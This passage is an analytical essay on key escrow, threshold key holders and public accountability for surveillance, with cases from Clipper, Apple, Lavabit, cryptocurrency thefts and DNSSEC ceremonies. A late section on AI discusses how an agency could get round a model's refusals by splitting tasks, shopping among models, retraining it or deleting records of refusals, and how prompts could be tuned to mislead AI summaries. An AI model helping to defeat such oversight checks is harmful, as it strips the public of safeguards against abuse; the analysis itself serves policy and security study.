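The flaw became known because the NSA had lent Blaze the hardware and agreed to let him publish his results. His managers then defended the paper, although it embarrassed their own company. The two escrow agencies could have followed every procedure and never noticed the problem. Blaze later proposed replacing escrow agents with a much larger group of people.

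### The experts' warning about recoverable keys

Governments kept looking for a workable form of escrow. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), eleven cryptographers and security experts, including Abelson, Anderson and Blaze, argued that the main difficulties came from what governments wanted, whatever the design. They specifically applied this argument to designs that split the keys by secret sharing.

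Three demands from the authorities caused most of the trouble. They wanted access without the user's knowledge, to all encryption, and almost immediately at any hour. Each demand removes a safeguard. A business that keeps a spare key for its own files can tell its staff about it, audit every use and store the key in a bank's safe deposit box, but a safe deposit box won't work if the key must be available at any hour.

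Fast access to keys also requires a network linking many police forces to the places where the keys are stored. Abelson and colleagues thought this network would be extraordinarily difficult to secure. They noticed that official specifications focused on ensuring that authorised people could get a key but included no method for keeping everyone else out, which is much harder.

According to the report's revised 1998 edition, nobody had published a substantive reply. The report didn't analyze the benefits to the police, so it establishes that escrow is costly and risky but doesn't settle whether those benefits might justify it.

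The warning from Abelson and colleagues applies only partly to the protest agency's quorum. Clipper and its successors would have weakened the protection of everybody's communications so that the police could read a few. A lock on data that an agency already holds, or on a list of 200 names, adds a barrier where there was none. Abelson and colleagues say that small systems of this sort aren't hard to build. But their warning does apply if the agency first has to make everyone's messages readable to get the data it would lock.

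### Apple's list from two jurisdictions

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that American users stored in iCloud. Before uploading a photo, each phone would compute a digital fingerprint of it and compare that fingerprint with a list of fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations. The comparison would be encrypted, so the result couldn't be read on the phone.

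Apple's use of secret sharing was unusual because the threshold counted suspicious photos instead of people who consented. Every matching photo gave the company one share of a key, and it needed about 30 shares to see any of the matches. An Apple employee would then look at the images before the company reported the user.

Critics immediately asked what would happen if a government added other pictures to the list, such as a protest poster. Apple responded with a second threshold, under which a fingerprint would go on the list only if it came from at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions, not controlled by the same government. Apple also promised to publish a code that would let users check that everyone had the same list, and to refuse any government's request to look for other material.

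The rule sensibly addressed the problem of holders who answer to the same authority, which Clipper's designers had ignored. It would have stopped a single government from slipping in an entry through its own national organisation. But two friendly governments could still have worked together to add one, and users couldn't tell from a fingerprint what picture it came from. Apple's promise to refuse was only a company policy, which a legislature could override.

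More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Within weeks, outside researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software and produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints, although Apple said its later checks would catch such errors. In October, fourteen researchers, many of whom had written the 1997 report, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which argued that scanning on people's own devices creates a tool for mass surveillance that governments would want to extend.

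Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. In 2023, it explained that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Since the system never ran, nobody knows whether the two-jurisdiction rule would have held. Public criticism stopped the expansion before any list existed, which was possible only because Apple had announced its plan in advance.

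### A court order for one man's key

Lavabit was a small American email service with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. In the summer of 2013, the FBI obtained an order to collect information about who was writing to one account. It then demanded the encryption keys for the whole service from Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, who was the only key holder.

Levison objected that the keys would expose all his customers. He offered to collect the information about the one account himself, but the government didn't accept his terms. Its lawyers said it would filter out everyone else's data, but the other users would have had to rely on the FBI's restraint. When the court ordered him to hand over the keys, he supplied a printout in type too small to use. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy.

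Lavabit's owner gave in after two days and handed over the keys, but he shut down the service the next day, so they were of little use for watching its customers from then on. A gag order barred him from telling the customers why. In 2014, an appeals court upheld the penalty, mainly because he hadn't raised his legal arguments properly in the lower court.

Having more holders would have given Levison only limited extra protection. A judge can fine five people as well as one, and if the threshold is three, only three have to give in. Holders can resist such an order for long only if the law protects refusal or some of them live outside the court's jurisdiction.

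### Britain's secret demand to Apple

Britain tried to extend its power beyond its borders. In December 2022, Apple confirmed the end of its scanning plan and announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores the keys to a user's iCloud data only on the user's devices. Apple can't read this data even if a court orders it to.

In January 2025, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to provide data. The double lock applies to such notices, so a judicial commissioner presumably approved this one. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February, so the government got the protection removed without needing anyone's key.

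The order apparently covered iCloud users everywhere, not only in Britain. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes a filing to this effect at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The filing was based on "assumed facts", which let the tribunal discuss the case in public without confirming that the order existed. Under those assumptions, the order didn't permit bulk collection. The authorities would still have needed warrants, though one warrant could cover several people in the same investigation.

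American politicians objected strongly, and their pressure may have had some effect. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued another aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's original case because circumstances had changed. Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group with its own case at the tribunal, announced in August 2026 that Apple had filed a second complaint.

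The government refused throughout to say whether any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) rejected its attempt to keep even the names of the parties secret. But in February 2026, Britain's information regulator, the ICO, ruled that the Home Office could still refuse to confirm or deny the notice's existence to a member of the public who had asked about it.

The tribunal ended this position on 19 November 2026, when it stated in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the judges cited American politicians' remarks and British press stories that quoted officials. They concluded that Britain's adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they couldn't find elsewhere. The tribunal didn't decide whether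 the notice is lawful, and the hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027. British users still can't turn the feature on.

The government says its powers have strict safeguards and that judges and elected ministers, not technology companies, should decide such matters. That is a serious argument against letting a company decide alone. But the public could join the debate only because people had leaked the order. If everyone who knew had kept quiet, British users would have seen a security feature disappear without explanation.

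### Five keys within one company's reach

Thieves also look for ways around a quorum, and cryptocurrency gives them a strong incentive. In 2022, Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, held players' money in a store that released funds when five of nine computers, called validators, approved a withdrawal. Stealing the money would have been difficult if a thief had needed to break into five independent organisations.

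The games company Sky Mavis held four of the nine signing keys. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the company's permission. When thieves got into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022, they could produce all five signatures they needed. They took more than $600 million, and the FBI later blamed North Korean hackers.

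The threshold worked as designed, since five keys signed. But there were fewer independent decisions than keys, as with Shamir's company president, who held three shares. Even someone who knew about the four keys might not have known about the temporary permission. A surveillance quorum could weaken unnoticed in the same way if a holder who went on leave let a colleague sign and never revoked that permission.

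Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money. It then raised the threshold to eight of nine keys. This made theft harder, but it also reduced the number of keys needed to block a withdrawal to two, so a company with four keys could now block any withdrawal by itself.

### Signers who approved the wrong thing

Ronin's thieves could sign without the other organisations, but those who stole from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 tricked authorised people into signing. Three signers, including the chief executive, approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Their signatures gave the thieves control of an account, and the thieves took nearly $1.5 billion. The FBI again blamed North Korea.

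The display software had shown the signers a false description of the transaction. The devices that held their keys displayed the real data, but mostly as code that a person can't easily read. All three signers relied on the same description, so the second and third signatures added little protection. In a surveillance quorum, a false summary could likewise lead key holders to approve a list of 4,000 names when they believed it had 200. Each holder needs to see the actual list through software that the agency doesn't control.

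A case from April 2026 combined this problem with a low threshold. Drift, a trading platform, had a five-member security council in which any two members could act. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that attackers deceived two members into signing transactions that gave away control of the platform. An ordinary transaction on Drift's network expires after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that keeps a signature valid indefinitely. Fortune (2026) reports that the transactions took effect weeks later. The platform lost about $280 million.

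Drift had also recently removed the delay between the council approving a change and the change taking effect. The analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), called this delay the platform's last line of defence. A day's wait might have given the other three members time to notice the attack. The security company Halborn (2026) adds that a move to the two-of-five rule had made the attack easier.

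If each of five members had an independent 10% chance of falling for a deception, at least two would fall for it about 8% of the time, and at least three would less than 1% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, since colleagues tend to make the same mistakes.

Old consents would be dangerous for surveillance too. The director could collect signatures in the week after a bombing, when people are frightened, and use them months later to monitor a protest. The holders' system should make each consent expire, and any expansion of surveillance should wait a few days after the last signature unless somebody's life is in danger.

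Keeping the keys safe may not be enough to protect a system. In September 2026, someone took about $320 million in bitcoin from the Liquid Network, which a federation of more than 80 companies manages. The network said its key was not compromised, according to the Straits Times' *Bitcoin network says $405 million stolen in latest crypto hack* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars. An outside expert thought a bug had let someone create tokens not backed by bitcoin and exchange them for real bitcoin. If so, the federation's machines released the money because the request met their rules. The FBI's filtering tool similarly bypassed the approval rule for queries.

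### An election nobody could count

Losing a key can be as damaging as having it stolen. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, held an online election in autumn 2025 for seven posts, including president. The votes were encrypted, and three trustees each held part of the key. The association required all three parts for decryption so that no two trustees could secretly read individual ballots.

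One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". There was no spare copy, so nobody could ever learn the result, and the association had to run the election again.

For the second vote, the association required only two of the three trustees to decrypt the ballots, trading some safety for availability. If each trustee independently had a 5% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three election would fail about 14% of the time and a two-of-three election about 0.7%. But two trustees could now read the ballots together, which the first rule had prevented. Yung resigned, and Turner reports that Michel Abdalla, the association's president, whose term was about to end, took his place. This is probably harmless in a friendly academic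 society, but if the head of an agency took over a vacant share in a surveillance quorum, one of the key holders would be the person the quorum was meant to restrain.

A lost key and a refusal have the same effect on a system. Nobody has suggested that Yung lost his key on purpose, but a holder who wanted to block a request without admitting it could claim to have lost theirs. Holders could use this excuse much as René Carmille used technical problems, though each could use it only once. The possibility of lost keys also gives a government a reason to insist on a lower threshold or a spare copy, and whoever keeps the spare copy doesn't need the holders.

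The association could rerun its election a month later, but a locked archive of evidence in a murder case might be irreplaceable. For a monitor that stays at its 200 names, a lost key mainly delays the next expansion, so its designers could risk a higher threshold than an archive's designers could.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

One system with a small quorum has operated publicly since 2010. Computers look up web addresses in a worldwide directory called the domain name system. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. Someone who stole this key could help forge answers for any address.

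ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven volunteer key holders from the internet community, who come from different countries and don't work for ICANN. At least three must normally attend to switch on the device, which they do at a ceremony about four times a year. Another seven people hold shares for recovering the backup, and five of them must take part to recover it.

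ICANN publishes the script for each ceremony and broadcasts the event live. Auditors attend, and the participants record every step, including the numbers on the tamper-evident bags. Before the device signs anything, someone reads out a fingerprint of the request so that others can compare it with their copy. People in the room and viewers at home can therefore check the request separately, whereas Bybit's signers depended on one screen.

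The ceremonies have had problems. In February 2020, a safe wouldn't open, and a locksmith had to drill it. Two months later, the pandemic kept most of the holders at home. Some of them mailed their keys to ICANN, and a small team held the ceremony while witnesses watched remotely. The team signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, so that the next ceremonies could be postponed.

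The volunteers' control is also limited. They carry ordinary metal keys to boxes inside the sites, and the smart cards that operate the device stay in those boxes, which ICANN could drill open. The main protection against ICANN's own staff is that so many people would see them do it or later find a gap in the recordings. The ceremonies therefore combine a small quorum with a large audience, which is closer to the old check of needing many people than the three-of-seven rule suggests.

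They are also an easy case for a quorum. The holders do almost the same thing each time, months before it is needed, and hardly anyone wants them to refuse. A live broadcast doesn't harm any suspect's privacy. A surveillance quorum would have to judge disputed requests, sometimes within hours, and keep suspects' names secret. It could still copy some of the method, for example by publishing how many people a request covers, which holders consented and the code that identifies the version they signed.

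### Thieves and governments

Cryptocurrency thefts are useful evidence about carelessness, but the attackers have different aims and abilities from a government. Thieves want money. The Paypers' *EU entity may have lost USD 106 million, says ZachXBT* (2026) puts the theft from the exchange Binance in autumn 2026 at about $6.4 billion. No watch list would sell for that much, so ordinary criminals would probably be less interested in a surveillance quorum. Foreign intelligence services might be more interested. Fortune reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis attributes about 60% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 to North Korea, so at least one state already puts considerable effort into deceiving small groups of key holders.

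A government that wants to expand its own monitoring has less need to deceive anyone. It can order a holder to sign, as the court ordered Levison, or order a company to remove the lock. It can dismiss people who refuse, as the Trump administration did with an oversight board, or ask the legislature to abolish the quorum. North Korea's hackers have no such powers over an exchange in Dubai. But a government with working courts can't take what it wants and disappear. Apple can sue the Home Office, a kind of recourse Ronin's players didn't have against the hackers.

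The thefts also make quorums seem to fail more often than they do. Newspapers don't report the thousands of jointly controlled accounts that nobody robs, and without a count of those accounts, no one can calculate a failure rate from the famous cases.

In another respect, cases involving money make a quorum look safer than it would be in surveillance, because theft leaves money missing from somebody's account. Even so, Sky Mavis took six days to notice that more than $600 million was gone. If the director of the protest agency got three signatures by trickery, the monitor would start watching 4,000 more people, and nothing would be missing from anyone's records to reveal it.

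## Designs that bring more people into the decision

If three of five key holders approved an expansion under pressure or by mistake, outsiders might never hear of it. Some cryptographers have therefore designed systems that unlock data only if many people take part or at least find out. Most are for locked phones or encrypted messages, and none is for a government's own watch list. Each tries to restore part of the check that came from needing many people, but they leave out different parts.

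### Five thousand strangers

Two years after finding the flaw in the Clipper chip, Blaze suggested giving key shares to thousands of ordinary computers instead of two agencies (*Key Escrow without Escrow Agents*, 1996). He called the draft "rather half-baked", but developed the idea and published it later that year as *Oblivious key escrow*.

The owner of a key splits it into, for example, 5,000 shares, any 500 of which can rebuild it. The owner's software sends each share to a randomly chosen computer on the internet, with instructions about when to release the share, and then destroys the list of recipients. After that, nobody knows who holds the shares. To recover the key, the owner must broadcast a request to the whole network. Each computer that holds a share records the request and waits, perhaps for a week, so that the real owner can object if an impostor sent it.

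Police who wanted the key against the owner's wishes would also have to ask for it in public, which Blaze jokingly named "angry mob cryptanalysis". They couldn't serve a court order on shareholders they can't identify, so they might explain the case on the television news and ask the shareholders to ignore the instructions they were given.

Of these designs, this one comes closest to the old check, because it asks many people for their own judgement and makes a secret request impossible. It also addresses the problem that defeated Lavabit's owner, whom a judge could fine because everyone knew he had the key. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Job for netescrow?* (1996), one early reader asked whether shareholders who refused would also be in contempt of court. He thought a single operator would probably give in sooner than a group of anonymous "crypto-anarchists".

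The threshold is low because computers break down and people throw them away. If any 500 of the 5,000 shares are enough, the owner can recover the key even after losing 90% of them. But the low threshold also makes refusal very weak. The scheme works like a referendum that needs only 10% support to pass, so blocking a request takes 4,501 refusals. Suppose each shareholder independently has a 20% chance of consenting to a bad request, like the five holders in the earlier example. About 1,000 would consent, and the police would practically always succeed. If the chance were 5%, only about 250 would consent, and the police would practically always fail.

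In the week after a bombing, 10% would probably be easy to reach, and people are poor judges of a suspect they already hate. Raising the threshold to 2,500 would require much broader support, but the owner would permanently lose the key if more than half the computers disappeared.

Thieves could also collect 500 shares without asking anyone. Many of the 5,000 computers might now be in the data centres of a few cloud companies, so there could be far fewer independent holders than shares. Blaze suggested requiring shares from several kinds of holder, for instance from different countries, which would help.

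A public appeal warns the suspect, so the scheme can't be used for covert surveillance. It would better suit an archive, such as the recordings from a closed investigation. Blaze said he wasn't entirely serious about proposing it as a general solution.

### Twelve visits to open one phone

Boyd, Boyen and colleagues (2017), in *Key Recovery*, argued that in any worldwide escrow scheme, recovering a key should take considerable effort and everybody should know about every attempt. They proposed making the effort computational, but a rich government can buy more computers. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, would instead require the police to go and find people.

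Their scheme unlocks phones that the police have already seized:

1. Every phone registers regularly, perhaps once a week or once a month, on a public list that hides who owns it.
2. Each phone secretly picks a number of other phones from the list at random, for example 18. Even its owner doesn't know which ones.
3. When the police seize a locked phone, they connect to its security chip, which gives them the selection in encrypted form along with a random number.
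4. The police take the encrypted selection to a fixed group of custodians, which might include courts, government agencies, universities and civil-rights groups. If the custodians accept the request, they jointly decrypt the selection and reveal the identity numbers of the 18 phones.
5. The police trace the owners through phone companies and visit them. Each owner's phone signs the random number over a short-range connection and stays locked while it does so.
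6. Once the police have 12 signatures, the seized phone checks them and opens.

An attacker who already controlled 12 of the 18 phones could skip the visits. Because the phone chooses at random, the chance of this is

p = Σ (from *i* = *t* to *m*) C(*m*, *i*) × *q*ⁱ × (1 − *q*)ᵐ⁻ⁱ

where *m* is the number of phones selected, *t* is the number of signatures needed, *q* is the share of all phones that the attacker controls, and C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* phones from *m*. It is the same kind of sum as the one for five key holders who each consent with a fixed probability. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler give a chance of less than 1% for an attacker with 35% of all phones, and less than one in a million for an attacker with 15%. The formula gives these values for 12 of 18:

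| Share of all phones the attacker controls | Chance of controlling at least 12 of the 18 |
|---|---|
| 15% | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 25% | About 1 in 4,300 |
| 35% | About 1 in 160 |
| 50% | About 1 in 8 |

In a country with 50 million phones, 35% is 17.5 million, far more than an ordinary criminal could control. A phone manufacturer might reach that number by registering millions of fake phones, but anyone could see the public list suddenly grow. The calculation also assumes that the attacker already knows which 18 phones to look for, so the custodians' refusal would be a further obstacle.

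The visits bring back much of the labour that surveillance once required. If the protest agency had seized the phones of all 4,000 people in the crowd, it would have needed 48,000 signatures. If each signature took two officers half a day, the agency would have spent 48,000 working days, more than half of the 90,000 that its 3,000 staff needed in the earlier example, and each additional phone would have required another 12 visits. Tens of thousands of people would also have known that the police were opening phones, many more than ever worked on the programme.

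Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler explicitly don't expect the owners to decide whether a request is lawful. An owner learns only that the police want to open some phone, not whose it is or why. Seven of the 18 owners could keep the phone locked by hiding from the police or refusing to cooperate, but they would have no facts on which to base an objection. The scheme's name and its comparison with jury service are a little misleading, since jurors hear the evidence. The scheme restores friction and visibility, but only the custodians can refuse as a matter of conscience.

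The Trustless Computing Association, an advocacy group, has suggested a system closer to a real jury. Citizens would have to be present in the server room and consent before anyone could read a state employee's emails under a court order. This would bring back human judgement, but it would be hard to organise for more than a few cases at a time.

The scheme makes an exception to the visits for a phone that stays in use without updating for a long time, perhaps six months. Such a phone would open with the custodians' approval alone, to discourage owners from keeping their phones off the list. A government that could keep someone's phone from reaching the list for that long might avoid the visits.

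Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler assume that at least one custodian is honest and that the phones' security chips have no flaws. They say the scheme is probably unsuitable for countries with authoritarian or unstable governments, where the police could secretly coerce every custodian or silence the owners they visit. The scheme therefore works best where courts and newspapers already restrain the police. Even in a democracy, people who are tired of visits might demand that the visits stop, rather than that the police unlock fewer phones.

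### Making secret orders leave a trace

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a faster way to make surveillance visible than visiting a dozen strangers. Their design covers the court orders that US police use to get people's data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the customer. Many seals meant to be temporary become permanent because the court forgets about them. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement concerning 57,392 accounts, and the public knows this only because the company chose to publish the figures.

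In the proposed system, a judge who issues an order posts a cryptographic commitment to it on a public record that nobody can edit. The commitment keeps the order secret but prevents the judge from changing it before it is revealed. The judge also posts the date when the seal expires, so the public knows when to ask for the order.

The police post to a public record a cryptographic commitment to the request they send the company, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the request matches a judge's order without revealing either document. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this design, a company that checked the public record would have found no orders matching his forgeries.

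The courts could also publish totals without collecting all the secret orders in one place. Each of about 900 federal judges would split their figures into twelve shares and send one to each of twelve appeals courts. Those courts would jointly calculate, for instance, how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times. No individual judge's figures would be exposed unless all twelve courts' computers were compromised.

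This system depends on somebody posting honestly. If the police and a company agree to keep a request off the record, the public will have nothing to notice. Frankle and colleagues leave such cases to the judge at a later trial, who should ask whether the evidence has the proper records. But intelligence agencies rarely need to show their evidence to a trial judge. The system would not have exposed the three telegraph companies in the SHAMROCK programme, which cooperated in secret for thirty years.

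Someone who steals an ordinary escrow key can use it for years without leaving a trace. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021) tried to prevent this by requiring a public notice before anything can be decrypted. In their design, each message includes a second encrypted copy, which the police can open only if they have already activated a warrant that covers it. Activating the warrant automatically publishes a notice.

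The system's designers decide at setup how much each notice reveals and which warrants the system will accept. They could, for example, limit the total number of targets. If the protest agency's limit were 1,000, the director couldn't add the crowd of 4,000 even with a judge's approval. He would have to get the whole system replaced, which would be much harder to do quietly.

This works only for messages sent after the police activate the warrant. To cover older messages, the system would need a kind of encryption that needs no stored key and opens when someone proves that a notice has appeared. Cryptographers doubt that such encryption can exist in general. Green and colleagues proved that any system with their guarantees for old messages would require a version of it, and they suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse. This is a serious problem for an agency that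 stores everyone's messages in case it needs them later.

### Committees that nobody can find

To get round this problem, Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues returned to key holders in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* (2023). In their example, people send messages anonymously, and the police can find out who sent a message but can't read it. Each user has a new secret for each period, such as a month. The company that runs the service keeps half of the secret, and the other half is encrypted with a key split among a committee of computers.

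The system picks each new committee at random from a large pool of computers, and nobody else can tell which ones it has picked. Each member does its work, passes its part of the key to the next committee in encrypted form and erases its own copy before it sends the messages that reveal its identity. A thief or a government that wanted to corrupt the members would learn who they were only after they had erased their parts of the key. Even a majority of the pool couldn't reconstruct a user's secret without the company's half.

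To identify a sender, the police need a warrant signed by a judge. They must also post an encrypted copy of the warrant for an auditor and a short summary for the public. The summary might give the number of people under surveillance and the court's name. If a thief copied a judge's signing key, the court could notice from the summaries that there were more warrants in its name than it had issued. The people under surveillance wouldn't be told.

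The director can study the habits of five named key holders, offer them jobs and wait for one to retire. He can't do this to a committee that changes before he can find it. But the committee's computers check only that a judge signed the warrant and have no access to the target's name, so they would approve a warrant for a journalist just as they would one for a kidnapper. The director therefore no longer needs to win over the holders, but he still needs the judge, whom Fetzer and colleagues assume to be honest. They assume the same of the auditor, although they recommend dividing that role among several people.

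They also acknowledge that if someone stole the judge's key, the system would ensure that somebody noticed the unauthorised surveillance but wouldn't prevent it. The design is impractical for now, because each encrypted message would take up at least 1.5 megabytes by their estimate.

### Witnesses for software updates

A government could defeat most of these designs by changing the software that enforces them. In February 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple write a special version of the iPhone's software to help it unlock a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. Apple publicly fought the demand. In Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford argued that even if Apple won, people would have reason to fear that a government could secretly force it, or any other software company, to sign a version with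 a backdoor. Publishing the source code doesn't solve this, because few users build the software themselves and check that it matches the version the company distributes.

Ford proposed that many outside witnesses, as well as the company, sign each update. Boing Boing's *Using distributed code-signatures to make it much harder to order secret backdoors* gives an example with 8,000 possible witnesses in different countries, in which a phone refuses any update that fewer than 4,000 have signed. A signature confirms only that the company asked the witness to sign the update, not that the witness approves it or considers it safe. If witnesses signed an update that most users never received, people would suspect that the company had made it for a few particular phones.

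This adds many potential leakers. At the earlier example's leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the chance that at least one of 4,000 witnesses would leak in a year is about 33%. Later systems publish the record automatically, so they don't have to rely on anyone's courage. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes software that rejects a signature unless it appears in a public log, where monitoring programs can raise an alarm about unexpected signatures.

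Ford conceded that a government could still bribe, coerce or hack thousands of witnesses, though it would probably be found out eventually. Witnesses also can't stop a company from putting a backdoor in everyone's phone, or an undercover employee from adding a flaw that looks like an accident. Witnesses would have made no difference in the San Bernardino case, where the demand was already public. Jonathan Zdziarski, an iPhone forensics expert, thought the idea could give people a false sense of security.

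The witness networks in use are also far smaller than the one Boing Boing imagined. A sample policy for Sigsum from the Swedish university KTH lists three witnesses and requires signatures from two of them. According to transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network*, one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the entire ArmoredWitness network, and the system would be stronger with more independent operators. Several signatures may represent only one organisation, as Ronin's players discovered.

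Even a small network could help a surveillance quorum whose keys sign watch lists, since engineers could otherwise remove the signature check from the software. If the agency's servers ran only publicly logged software, the director couldn't secretly install a version without the check. But the log would contain only the new version's digital fingerprint, and software often changes for ordinary reasons, so someone outside the agency would still have to examine the code to learn what had changed. The servers' hardware would also have to block unlogged software, since the director controls the building.

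### AI as one of the hands

A witness's computer follows a fixed rule, without judging the update it signs. By contrast, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate attempts to gain power. If the software an agency used to read people's messages could also refuse, automating the agency wouldn't remove every possible objector.

An AI model might in one way be better placed than a clerk to object. A model that handled the whole extension to the protest crowd would have the 4,000 names, the source of the list and the director's instructions, while each of the 3,000 staff saw only a fragment. But the director could divide the work into small tasks for separate copies of the model, each with as little information as a clerk. The copies could share that information only if the agency's system allowed it, whereas clerks can talk to each other.

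Copies of one model also tend to refuse or comply together, so thousands of them provide hardly more independent judgement than one. Buying models from several companies can make matters worse, because the director needs only one that complies. Suppose he can choose among five models, and each would refuse a particular bad order with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, compared with 40% for a single model. In key-holder terms, this is a 1-of-5 threshold, since the order is blocked only if all five refuse.

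If the system required all five models to agree before the work could start, the chance of the bad order going through would fall to 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Diversity among models therefore helps only if the agency can't choose between them, and someone outside the agency has to impose that rule. The models would also have to make different mistakes, which may well not happen if they were trained on similar text.

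A developer can also retrain a model so that it stops refusing. Changing the minds of 3,000 clerks would take years, and some would talk about it, but a small team could retrain a model and replace every copy in a day. A developer that wants to keep limits on how its model is used may come under heavy pressure to drop them, as Anthropic did from the US Defense Department.

Public logging could make a secret replacement harder. The agency's servers could be configured to run only models whose fingerprints were in a witnessed log, so outsiders would know when the model had changed. A fingerprint wouldn't show whether the new version refused less often, so an independent tester would have to give both versions the same improper requests and publish how often each refused. The agency's instructions to the model would need similar treatment, because changing a paragraph of them can affect the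 model's behaviour without changing the model itself.

A model's refusal is also easy to hide. When Comey refused to sign in 2004, the White House had to consider that he might resign and explain why. The only record of a model's refusal may be a line in the agency's own files, which the director can delete. The refusal would be more useful if the system automatically sent a record of it to an inspector or to all five key holders.

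Such a model may be safest as an additional veto, able to block a request but never to supply one of the three approvals required. If the five holders approve 5.8% of bad requests, as in the independent example, and the model blocks 60% of those, about 2.3% still get through. A badly trained model that approved everything would leave the holders no worse off, provided that they didn't take its approval as reassurance. But a model that blocked too much could delay the search for a kidnapped child, so the holders would need a way to overrule it, perhaps with the consent of all five.

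### When the holders all read the same summary

Key holders might also use AI to help them decide. A request to watch 4,000 people could come with tens of thousands of pages, and holders could use a model to find the passages that matter, check the list for people with no connection to the case, and identify whether the request goes beyond the last one. Holders who now have three minutes for each request would surely decide better with that help.

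But if all five holders read the same summary, they will share its errors. Suppose the summary omits the main problem in one bad request out of ten, and each holder has a 5% chance of consenting when the problem is included but a 90% chance when it is omitted. A 3-of-5 quorum then approves about 10% of bad requests, because it almost always approves those where the summary omits the problem. If each holder instead used a separate assistant, with errors unrelated to the others', the quorum would approve only about 2%. Each holder would be equally reliable in both cases, with a 13.5% chance of consenting to a bad request.

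The director could make the shared errors much more common by writing the request or choosing the model. He might learn which phrases lead the model to describe a protest as a security threat, and privately test a hundred drafts before submitting one. A single false description deceived Bybit's three signers in much the same way.

Using different assistants would reduce this risk, especially if the holders chose them and the agency didn't know which ones. Each holder could also read a random sample of the original documents before seeing any summary. Even ten names out of 4,000, chosen by the holder, could reveal that the list includes people who were just walking home.

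A good assistant would also let the holders approve requests faster. If three of the five holders must each spend three minutes reading a request, the group can approve requests for about 67,000 people a year. If an assistant lets each holder decide in 20 seconds, the limit rises to about 600,000. To keep the old limit, a legislature would have to write a maximum number of people per year into the rules, since reading time would no longer enforce it.

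### The case against building any access system

Many security experts would object to this line of research because an access system for encrypted data creates a new way in, and somebody less trustworthy may get hold of it however carefully its designers choose who may use it. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler accept this argument as nearly true by definition. Green and colleagues add that states have already attacked surveillance systems and that the systems' operators have abused them.

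In the San Bernardino case, *iPhone security and applied cryptography experts* (2016) told the court that Apple would probably lose control of the software the FBI wanted, through theft or further legal orders. They warned that the case could set a precedent for turning televisions and other consumer goods into surveillance tools. They also feared that people would stop trusting automatic security updates. If users turned those updates off, they would be easier targets for ordinary criminals, and a quorum or public log would not offset that harm.

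The benefits are uncertain too, because determined criminals can add their own strong encryption, which is freely available. Fetzer and colleagues answer that police still find surveillance useful, since not every criminal has the skill or patience to do this. That is probably true, but it means an access system would work better against careless people than against the professional criminals and terrorists governments usually mention when they ask for one.

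Designing a better backdoor also carries a political danger. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler worry that governments could use research like theirs to justify much worse systems. A legislature might approve the access because experts had found a responsible way to provide it, then drop safeguards such as the visits and the civil-rights groups a few years later to save money. Removing a safeguard from a working system is much easier than building the system. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler published anyway because opposition from cryptographers hadn't stopped governments from demanding access. Australia, for example, passed a law in December 2018 to compel companies to help.

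For messages and phones that only their users can open today, the objections to access seem stronger than the case for it. Access could harm everyone who uses the technology, and even the most careful designs rely on honest judges, custodians or manufacturers. These objections, like the experts' 1997 warning about key escrow, are much weaker against locking data that an agency can already read. But the agency could also delete that data or never collect it, and then it wouldn't need key holders or witnesses to protect the data.
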